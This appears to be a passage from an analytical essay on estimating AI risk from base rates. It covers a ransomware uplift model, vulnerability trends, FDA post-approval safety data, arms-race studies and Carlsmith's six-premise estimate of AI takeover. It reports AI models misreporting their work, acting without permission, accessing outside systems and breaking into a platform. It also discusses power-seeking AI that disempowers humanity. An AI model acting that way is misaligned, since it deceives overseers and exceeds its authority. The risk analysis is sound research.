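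The third step is to estimate a baseline value for every factor in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. Most of the data come from the few years before criminals widely used AI. The baseline is meant to describe an AI that can't solve even the easiest task in the tests used later, but the period fits that description only roughly, because by May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of those tests.

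The fourth step was to choose tests of AI ability that might predict changes in the factors. In the fifth, experts estimated the factors again for an AI with a given score, and the difference from their earlier estimates is the uplift. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible damage instead of one figure.

### A ransomware baseline

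Murray and colleagues publish the full working for one baseline, in which groups of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal operator. The groups break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the companies' data, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

Criminal groups can't be counted directly, so the analysts also had to estimate their number in steps. They started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware, a figure they extrapolated from LockBit, an operator with 193 such customers at its peak. They assumed that 200 of the 700 are groups of ten, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The share that both copy and encrypt data is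 particularly uncertain. Security firms' figures for how often ransomware attacks include data theft range from 30% to 96%, partly because the firms count different things. Replacing the 40% with those two figures would give 7 or 22 groups.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate, since victims and police mostly record attacks that worked. A calculation from working hours gave 150 attempts per group per year. Two others divided the number of successes that a group achieves or needs by an assumed success rate of about 10%, and gave 350 and 400. The analysts settled on 200. But they estimated the success rate itself at 6.4%, which would raise the 350 to about 550 and the 400 to about 625. The estimates of the formula's second and third factors, the number of attempts and the success rate, are therefore not independent.

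The definition of an attempt matters even more. One published count of ransomware attempts in 2022 is 493 million, or roughly 160,000 for each of the 3,000 or so potential attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that such counts include every fraudulent email or automated scan. Their own figure works out to 20 attempts per person, about 8,000 times lower. An analyst who took the number of attempts from one source and the success rate from another could be wrong by a factor of 8,000, even if both sources were accurate.

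Nine of the steps in an attack can fail. Their most likely probabilities of success run from 50% to 90%, and the product is 6.4%. On average a successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the rest is a 30% chance of paying a ransom that averages $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

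This is the cost of 128 successful attacks a year worldwide. The analysts had one way to check it. If all 3,000 people earned ransoms at the rate implied for these 100, the total would be about $600 million a year. The firm Chainalysis put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the check tests only the product of the factors. Twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. The check also can't test any estimate of what AI adds.

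### From test scores to uplift

The two tests were Cybench, a set of about 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that researchers were paid for finding. In October 2025, when the analysts ran their final simulations, the best published results they could find were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They converted each score into the hardest task that an AI with that score could probably solve.

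They then asked each expert to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and to estimate how many groups of attackers there would be, how often they would attack, and how often each step would succeed. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The ransomware model needed 50 such estimates, and each expert gave all of them again after a group discussion.

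Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data connect scores on these tests to real crime. For some factors the connection is remote. For example, they used Cybench to predict how often victims pay, because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI could help encrypt a victim's files. Uplift is therefore the part of all nine models that has no base rate, and the counted events supply only the starting point.

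The table shows the ransomware model's calculation from inputs to result. The values with AI come from simulated experts, described below. All entries are most likely values except those in the last three rows, which are calculated from most likely values in the same way as in the baseline.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
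| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all steps succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

No single factor changes dramatically. The total grows two and a half times in the middle column because four modest increases multiply.

The simulation in the sixth step gives quite different figures from the same inputs. For the AI of October 2025, its most likely total is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline product of $102 million. The figures differ because the experts' ranges are very wide. The chance of successfully running malicious code on the victim's machines, for example, ranges from 10% to 92%. When the simulation draws nine such values at random, one or two are usually low, so the most likely value for the whole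 chain is 1.6%, not 11%. Someone who compared the simulated total with the baseline would wrongly conclude that AI adds nothing.

Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing means, which include the rare and very expensive outcomes. Means are the right choice for expected damage, but they depend on the extreme values that experts know least about. For the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of simulated totals runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200.

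### Nine experts and their simulated replacements

The analysts approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel, and nine accepted. The nine agreed fairly well about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but much less about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

Experts disagreed about what keeps people out of the ransomware business. Some thought that technical skill was not the main obstacle, because operators choose whom to work with and LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin, so better AI would create few new groups. Others expected newcomers to manage without an operator by reusing old ransomware code. Experts also disagreed about how much AI would increase the number of attacks each group attempts. AI could do much of the slow technical work, but a group that attacks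 more often also attracts more attention from the police. Better tests of AI ability wouldn't settle either question, because both concern how criminals organise themselves.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same value for every task from the easiest to the hardest.

Repeating the human panel for every scenario would have taken too long, so it covered only the ransomware model described above. For the other eight, the analysts told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. They tested this substitute on the ransomware model first. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human answers on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in places the human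 panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes lowered their estimates when the AI could solve a harder task, which makes no sense because they had been told it could solve the easier ones too.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for the amateur who diverts invoices, because AI already helps people write convincing personal emails. It fell in the other two, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that an unreliable AI tool would get in the way of a skilled team. That is possible, but part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. The simulation calculates a mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely number of groups is 10, the mean is 13.5 when the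 limits are 1 and 40, but 10 when they are 8 and 12. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which could lower the expected damage by a quarter even if their most likely number stayed the same.

Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences deserve attention first. That is reasonable within the ransomware model. Comparisons between scenarios are weaker, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts. The main known fault of these simulated experts is that they underestimate quantities, and the size of that error may differ between scenarios.

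### What a workshop found wrong

The strongest published criticisms come partly from members of SaferAI. Four of them, including Murray, co-wrote the 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, which reviews SaferAI's method alongside others.

SaferAI's analysts partly address the workshop's complaint about unjustified independence by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. But much of the evidence behind the answers consists of averages over all small companies, and these hide differences in how well victims defend themselves, which affect every step. Suppose half of all companies are weak, so that each of nine steps succeeds 90% of the time, and half are strong, so that each succeeds 10% of the time. The average for every step is 50%, and nine steps at 50% give a success rate of 0.2%. The true rate is 19%, about a hundred times higher, because nearly all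 the successes are against weak companies. An expert who thought carefully about the conditions would notice that a victim who has already failed to stop eight steps is almost certainly weak, and would answer 90% for the ninth, but few people do that reliably 50 times in a row.

Another weakness is limited coverage. The ransomware model describes 10 groups and about $100 million of damage a year, while estimates for all cybercrime reach hundreds of billions. The workshop therefore fairly describes such results as lower bounds on the total, but the estimates for individual scenarios are not necessarily too low. SaferAI's analysts push those estimates up by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and by leaving out anything that defenders might do with it.

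The formula works less well for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline number of such attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise that the analyst then has to invent an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one. Their method works best when AI makes a familiar crime more common, and it is of little use when AI makes a new one possible.

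Jackson and colleagues regard validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, because insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but models of AI catastrophe have no equivalent records. Using AI models to simulate experts is also circular, because an AI model is then estimating how dangerous AI models are, and a more capable one might have reasons to distort its answers. Adding detail to a risk model doesn't help if nobody can measure the new parameters, and it can make a guess look precise.

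An alternative, proposed earlier in 2026 by some of the workshop report's authors, is a larger Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that affect it. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind, in which the AI's test score affects every uncertain step. The larger network adds variables for defences and other shared causes. In the example of weak and strong companies, a variable for the quality of defences would affect all nine steps, and the network would correctly return 19%.

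A network makes the structure of the calculation more realistic, but it needs even more of the numbers that are missing. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them without data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent defenders who respond to an attack and attackers who then respond to the defence.

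The two approaches also estimate different quantities. The network gives the probability that a threat crosses a threshold, such as the $1 billion in damage from a single incident in California's SB 53. SaferAI's formula gives expected damage per year. Even at $1.7 billion a year, the damage in the ransomware model would come from well over a thousand separate attacks of around $1 million each, none of which would be a catastrophe under that law. Murray and colleagues accept that a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and that analysts should model them separately.

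### The case for publishing numbers anyway

In their separate paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions can be proven wrong in a way that verbal ones can't. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly totals don't change, someone has to explain why. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any total. Numbers also show exactly where experts disagree, such as on whether AI would create new ransomware groups.

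This argument is weaker than it sounds for the whole ransomware model, because nearly any outcome would fit a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, and yearly totals also change when the police shut down an operator or companies stop paying. The argument is much stronger for single links, which researchers can test by counting active groups or measuring how many victims pay. They can also run uplift studies, in which novices attempt a task with and without an AI, and compare the difference with what the experts predicted. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial test. They add that two models may give different estimates of the damage in dollars and still rank the same defence first, which is often enough to make a decision.

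I think the case for publishing these estimates is sound, provided that nobody removes the ranges. SaferAI's analysts show each assumption, including the 29% of attacks that begin with a software flaw, so a critic can replace any of them and recalculate. A critic can't do this when an expert gives only a final probability.

### Base rates that move while people count

Another defect of the security record is that AI is changing the rates while analysts collect them. Reactor engineers did not face this problem with pumps and valves.

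Organisations recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled.

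Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%, implying that the exploited share fell by a third. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the yearly number would rise by about two-thirds. The three organisations' counts therefore put growth in this base rate at 37%, 67% or about 100%, presumably because they differ in what they accept as evidence of exploitation.

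The share of flaws exploited is also a poor measure of danger. When researchers use AI to search old code, they add thousands of flaws to the total, so the share can fall even if attackers are doing more harm. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. Until June, a typical monthly release covered about 100 flaws. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog.

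The mix of flaws is also changing, so a rate measured on the older mix may not hold for the new one. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI, and one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI finds let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

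Finding more software flaws may not lead to more attacks. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, the groups already have more vulnerable companies than they have time to attack. Doubling the number of flaws would therefore barely change the result, but an AI that did half the groups' work could double the number of attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It suggests that attackers may be using AI mainly to exploit known flaws faster, before customers install the fix. If so, a model should represent the increase through the number of attempts and their chance of success, because a count of flaws would not include it.

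In tests, the chance of a successful attack can change suddenly from one AI model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The result is not a success rate against real companies, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the success rate still jumped from zero to every completed run between models, unlike the gradual wear on a valve, and the previous year's average would not have predicted it.

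The October 2025 column in the ransomware table is therefore already out of date. But an analyst who updated it by taking the 2026 attack rate as a new baseline and multiplying by an uplift would count AI twice, because many of the attackers in the 2026 figures were already using it. The older baseline avoids the double count but no longer reflects current conditions.

### Theft of an AI model

The theft of an AI model could be an early step toward catastrophe. A thief would want the weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. Companies often lose data, so this step seems to have a good base rate.

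General breach rates are too broad, though. In a 2025 British government survey that Murray and colleagues cite, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, but that figure includes fraudulent emails. Attackers who get into a network also don't always steal data. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, they go on to remove data about 1 time in 7.5, and that is against small companies with modest defences. An AI developer should be harder to steal from, but it also attracts more capable attackers, and the ransomware data can't show which effect is larger.

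The closest of the nine scenarios, in which a state agency steals designs from a weapons manufacturer, is also one of the least reliable. No human panel estimated its uplift, and it is one of the two in which the simulated experts concluded that AI would reduce the damage. The record of past espionage is incomplete because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Known thefts therefore give only a minimum rate. The formula's first factor, the number of human attackers, also does not cover break-ins by AI systems, such as the one by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which the evaluator METR described that August.

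Knowing exactly how often AI models are stolen would not be enough to estimate the harm that follows. SaferAI had a smaller version of this problem in its scenario about stolen passwords. It modelled the theft in detail, but most of the harm comes after the thief sells the passwords, and for that part it made rough assumptions about a single use, ransomware. Stolen passwords have only a few uses, and investigators have seen most of them many times. But a stolen AI model could be used for fraud, espionage or weapons research, or only to build a competing product.

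There is no series of past model thefts from which to calculate how often they led to serious harm. An estimate would have to account for the thief's aims and computing power, and for how long the owner or a government would take to react. It would also have to subtract the harm the thief could have done anyway, since attackers can already modify models with published weights. The remainder is another uplift, and crime records provide no baseline for it.

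## Regulatory failures and arms races as sources of base rates

Regulatory failures and arms races, two familiar components that people propose for estimating AI risk, depend on how institutions behave, as does the speed of a government's reaction to the theft of an AI model. Both have long records, since regulators have approved thousands of drugs, and major powers have quarrelled and armed against each other for centuries. But unlike a ruptured valve, which is a failure under any reasonable definition, a regulatory failure or an arms race must be defined before a researcher can count it, and the choice of definition can change the rate by a factor of ten or more.

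### Drugs that needed a warning after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and published the results in *JAMA* in 2017. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they counted three kinds of safety event after approval: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), and public safety communications from the FDA. By February 2017 they had found 123 such events. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the events affected 32% of the drugs, or about 71, over a median of 11.7 years.

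With 222 drugs and 11.7 years, the exposure is roughly 2,600 drug-years, where a drug-year is one drug on the market for one year. The failure rate then depends on which events count:

| What counts as a failure | Events | Share of the 222 drugs | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds of event | 123 | 32% | 21 drug-years |
| Boxed warning or withdrawal | 64 | at most 29% | 41 drug-years |
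| Withdrawal only | 3 | 1.4% | 870 drug-years |

The share of drugs falls by a factor of 24 from the top row to the bottom. An analyst who wants "the chance that a regulator lets an unsafe product through" would change the estimate for a whole route by the same factor by choosing the bottom row instead of the top. The bottom row is also uncertain because it includes only three withdrawals, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%.

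No row measures how many people a drug harmed. The painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 for raising the risk of heart attacks, isn't in the count because the FDA approved it in 1999. If it were, it would add one withdrawal, the same as a drug that had injured a handful of patients. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe requires the frequency of the worst failures, which can't be calculated from a count that gives every failure equal weight.

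A second set of drugs shows that such rates can easily mislead when compared directly, because studies count different safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster procedure between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 69% later had some kind of safety action, compared with 32% in Downing's study. Most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings and precautions on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only 12 were boxed warnings, safety communications or withdrawals, so the rate under Downing's definition is at most 23%.

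Even "withdrawal" can mean either the loss of an approved use or removal from the market. The FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew the initial approved use for 11 of the 52 cancer drugs (21%), but only two of the 52 (4%) left the market for safety reasons.

All these figures also depend on how long the researchers followed the drugs after approval. Downing told Pharmacy Times that safety risks emerge on average four years after approval. An earlier *JAMA* study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and estimated the chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years. A two-year study would therefore make the regulator look much better than a twenty-year one.

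Downing did not regard the 123 events simply as mistakes by the FDA, and said that finding so many new risks showed that the agency takes the safety of drugs seriously throughout their lifetime. This view is reasonable, but it makes the count less reliable as a failure rate, because an agency that stopped looking for problems after approval would have a perfect record. A drug's side effect enters the statistics only if somebody investigates it, whereas a valve that fails to open stops the water whether or not anyone checks. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA's increased emphasis over the past decade on evidence gathered after approval. The recorded rate for newer drugs could therefore rise even if the drugs are no more dangerous.

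### AI laws without an approval stage

The FDA has traditionally required a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, generally in at least two well-controlled trials. The 32% and the 1.4% therefore cover only products that the FDA approved, and leave out drugs that failed their trials or that the FDA rejected. If the FDA could not have rejected drugs, more of the dangerous ones would have reached patients, but nobody can tell from the record of approved drugs how many more.

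The main laws on advanced AI in late 2026 do not make developers wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit two sets of requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (the SB 53 described earlier) and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. Both rely mainly on developers to assess their own models, document the results and report serious incidents.

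The drug figures can't be used as a minimum for AI. A regulator with a veto still had to issue warnings about a third of the drugs it approved, but we could infer that a weaker system would do worse only if it judged the same products. An AI model can be less dangerous than a drug or far more so, and a boxed warning has no agreed equivalent in AI. The drug record supports only the claim that, for any given set of products, removing the approval stage would let more unsafe ones onto the market. It doesn't give the size of the increase.

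The definitions are no more settled for AI than for drugs, and they affect both the count of failures and the measure of exposure. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore count toward exposure under the European law but not under California's. Definitions can also differ within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for these laws, says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing.

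Downing's list includes 123 safety events among 222 drugs. The nearest equivalent for AI will be California's summaries of critical safety incidents, but these will leave out the total number of AI systems, which is needed to calculate a base rate.

### Wallace and the 99 disputes

Political scientists have a longer record for arms races, and have argued about it for decades. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see whether each one followed an arms race and whether it escalated to all-out war. The result was so strong that it would be very useful in a decomposition if it were right.

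To identify arms races, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending over time and used it to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates to get an index that was supposed to be high only if both were arming quickly at the same time.

Of the 99 disputes, 28 followed an arms race, and 23 of those (82%) became wars. Of the other 71, 3 (4%) became wars. A dispute that followed an arms race was therefore about 19 times as likely to end in war. Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an early warning sign and may play a central part in escalation.

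The index multiplies the two countries' growth rates in military spending, so it is 100 if one country's spending grows by 20% a year and the other's by 5%, the same as if both grew by 10%. The first case is closer to one country arming while the other barely responds. Weede (1980), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, a three-page reply under the same title, objected that such one-sided build-ups could count as races.

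Weede also objected that the two world wars carried too much weight. Wallace had split each war into pairs of countries, so one war filled many rows of the data. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, after six years of world war. Countries that join the same war do not decide independently, just as the core melts at Fukushima were not independent events.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of the 23 wars that followed arms races were parts of the two world wars. If each world war counted once, 5 out of 10 disputes after an arms race would have become wars, and the rate would be 50% instead of 82%. With only 10 disputes, one more or one fewer war would also change the rate by about ten percentage points.

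### Diehl, Sample and a much smaller effect

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate Wallace's study. Wallace had never published his index values, so Diehl built a new index. He also changed how the cases were coded and examined 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. These percentages are consistent with 3 wars among 12 disputes preceded by an arms race and 10 wars among the other 74.

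A dispute after an arms race was still nearly twice as likely to end in war, but the difference could easily be luck. If races had no effect, 3 or more of the 13 wars would fall among those 12 disputes about one time in four. Diehl reported no apparent relationship, and adjusting for one-sided build-ups and for differences between the two centuries didn't change that. But 13 wars are too few to show that no relationship exists. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to 6, so the data are compatible with arms races making war somewhat less likely or several times more likely.

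Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the critics' measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. Every combination gave a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference, which weakens the objection about independence, at least for these data. One of the comparisons used Diehl's own index on a larger set of 257 disputes:

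| | After an arms race | Other disputes | Ratio | Share of wars avoided without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 became wars (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 84% |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 | 11% |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 31% |

The last column assumes that races cause the whole difference between the two rates, and asks how many wars would disappear if every dispute had the lower rate:

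Share avoided = 1 − P(war given no race) ÷ P(war)

For Sample's data, P(war) is 31 out of 257, or 12.1%, and P(war given no race) is 8.3%, so the share is 31%. The share matters more than the ratio to somebody deciding whether to fund an arms-control treaty, and it ranges from 11% to 84%. The proportion of disputes after an arms race that become wars is fairly consistent across the later studies, at about a quarter. Wallace's 82% is the outlier and is unsuitable as a base rate.

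### Whether the races caused the wars

Even the 31% is too high if something else leads countries both to race and to fight. Two countries that claim the same province may arm and go to war because of that dispute, and they might have fought without the new weapons. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, instead of testing again whether it exists.

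All three samples also consist of disputes, so they leave out cases where arming deterred a rival, which is usually what governments hope it will do. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) argues that earlier studies could not, for this reason, separate the escalating effect of arms races from the deterrent effect, and studies periods of rivalry instead.

Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races and 100 are not. The races deter some quarrels, so only 20 of the racing pairs have a serious dispute, compared with 50 of the others. If a quarter of the disputes between racing pairs become wars, and a tenth of the others do, each group has five wars. Anyone who looked only at disputes would conclude that racing makes war two and a half times as likely, even though a pair's chance of war is the same in both groups. In reality, racing may well cause disputes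 rather than deter them, but a sample that begins with disputes can't show whether racing makes them more or less common.

The same ambiguity affects AI. Companies will compete to build a very powerful technology, and its power will also make it more dangerous whether or not they compete. Someone who compared contested and uncontested technologies would then attribute some of that danger to the competition, and would overestimate how much risk slowing the race would remove.

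### From a war to an accident

People who cite arms races as a reason to worry about AI usually claim both that rivals will race and that racing makes a disaster more likely.

Studies of war help estimate how often rivals enter arms races, which usually gets less attention than what the races lead to. An arms race came before 28% of the disputes in Wallace's data, 14% in Diehl's and 21% in Sample's. Most serious disputes between major powers did not follow a race, even though these countries had strong reasons to compete. Forecasters don't need this base rate to tell whether AI companies are racing today, since several are openly competing to build the most capable models. It could help them estimate how often competition between two governments turns into a sustained race, but only after they choose among the definitions of an arms race.

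The second claim is harder to support from these data because their outcome is war, which governments choose or at least choose to risk, whereas a laboratory leak or the loss of control of an AI system is an accident. For racing to cause an accidental catastrophe, competition has to make a developer test less or release sooner, the shorter testing has to miss a dangerous fault that longer testing would have caught, and that fault has to cause the catastrophe. The records of disputes and wars contain no information about any of these links.

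The two cases also differ in what counts as a trial. The 25% and 26% figures are probabilities per dispute, so calculating a yearly risk of war also requires the number of disputes per year. A race between AI companies has no equivalent event that comes up a few times a decade and ends in either disaster or a settlement.

The war studies are more relevant to one route, in which governments race to build military AI and then fight. Even then, an AI catastrophe as defined earlier requires an AI system to play a necessary part, so a war over AI fought with existing missiles would not count.

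Drug approvals offer some evidence on whether hurrying leads to more accidents, which is closer to the second claim. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline, and among those with accelerated approval, as Brennan reports. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that drugs from accelerated procedures are 3.5 times as likely to get a boxed warning after approval. But in these cases the regulator was short of time, rather than a company trying to beat a rival. The difference may also come from the drugs themselves. The FDA may take until the deadline because a drug is hard to judge, and it often speeds up approval of drugs that treat serious diseases and have been tested on few patients. The evidence makes it more plausible that haste reduces safety, but it doesn't justify applying the 3.5 multiplier to AI.

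### Restraint and pressure among AI developers

Direct evidence from AI developers is mixed. In 2026 OpenAI twice held back work that competition should have encouraged it to finish. That August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

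The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports, from an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

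This is a clear counterexample to the claim that competition always overrides safety. A company in a close race gave up a more capable model because of its own safety tests, though no law required it to. But it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because commercial interest and safety both favoured holding this model back. Customers soon notice an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. The two would conflict over a fault that appears once in a hundred million uses, which customers are unlikely to encounter before the company has recovered its costs. The delay was also fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was undergoing tests at the UK AI Security Institute by December.

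Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such cases could be rare because competition usually outweighs safety concerns or because most models are good enough to release. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many models failed a developer's tests but were released anyway. Developers have little reason to publish that number, and they can reduce it by making their tests easier to pass.

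The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping its protections stronger than the competitor's. Under such a rule, one careless developer can lead a more careful one to lower its standards, and the effect can spread if several companies have similar rules. This makes the first link in the chain from racing to an accident more believable, but it doesn't show how often a developer would use the exception.

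The companies' public statements also suggest that they feel competitive pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI promises in a policy statement to work with other laboratories on shared standards and to argue for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". We would expect competitors to make such appeals if they each thought the pace was dangerous but feared falling behind if they slowed down alone. A company without that fear would have less need of an agreement.

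A less generous reading is that the leading companies would gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. Both readings may be partly right. Either way, the appeals are the opinions of well-informed people with a large financial interest, so they count as expert judgement rather than base rates.

Estimating how much competition weakens AI safety would require a table like Wallace's, comparing safety failures among developers who race with those among developers who don't. There are no data for the second group because every leading developer has serious rivals. This gap matters more because racing may weaken several safeguards at once. The closest substitute would be to compare releases that closely followed a rival's with releases that did not, recording how long the developer tested each model and what went wrong afterwards. Outsiders can easily find the release dates, but for the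 length and results of the tests they depend on what developers choose to publish.

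## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI takeover

Developers may never publish enough to show how often haste causes accidents, and there is no record of AI systems taking power from people. Even without such data, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the risk into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070.

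The top event is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and Carlsmith thinks a permanent loss of control to AI very probably would too.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. Such a system might seek power because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

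| Premise | What it claims about the period to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
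| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
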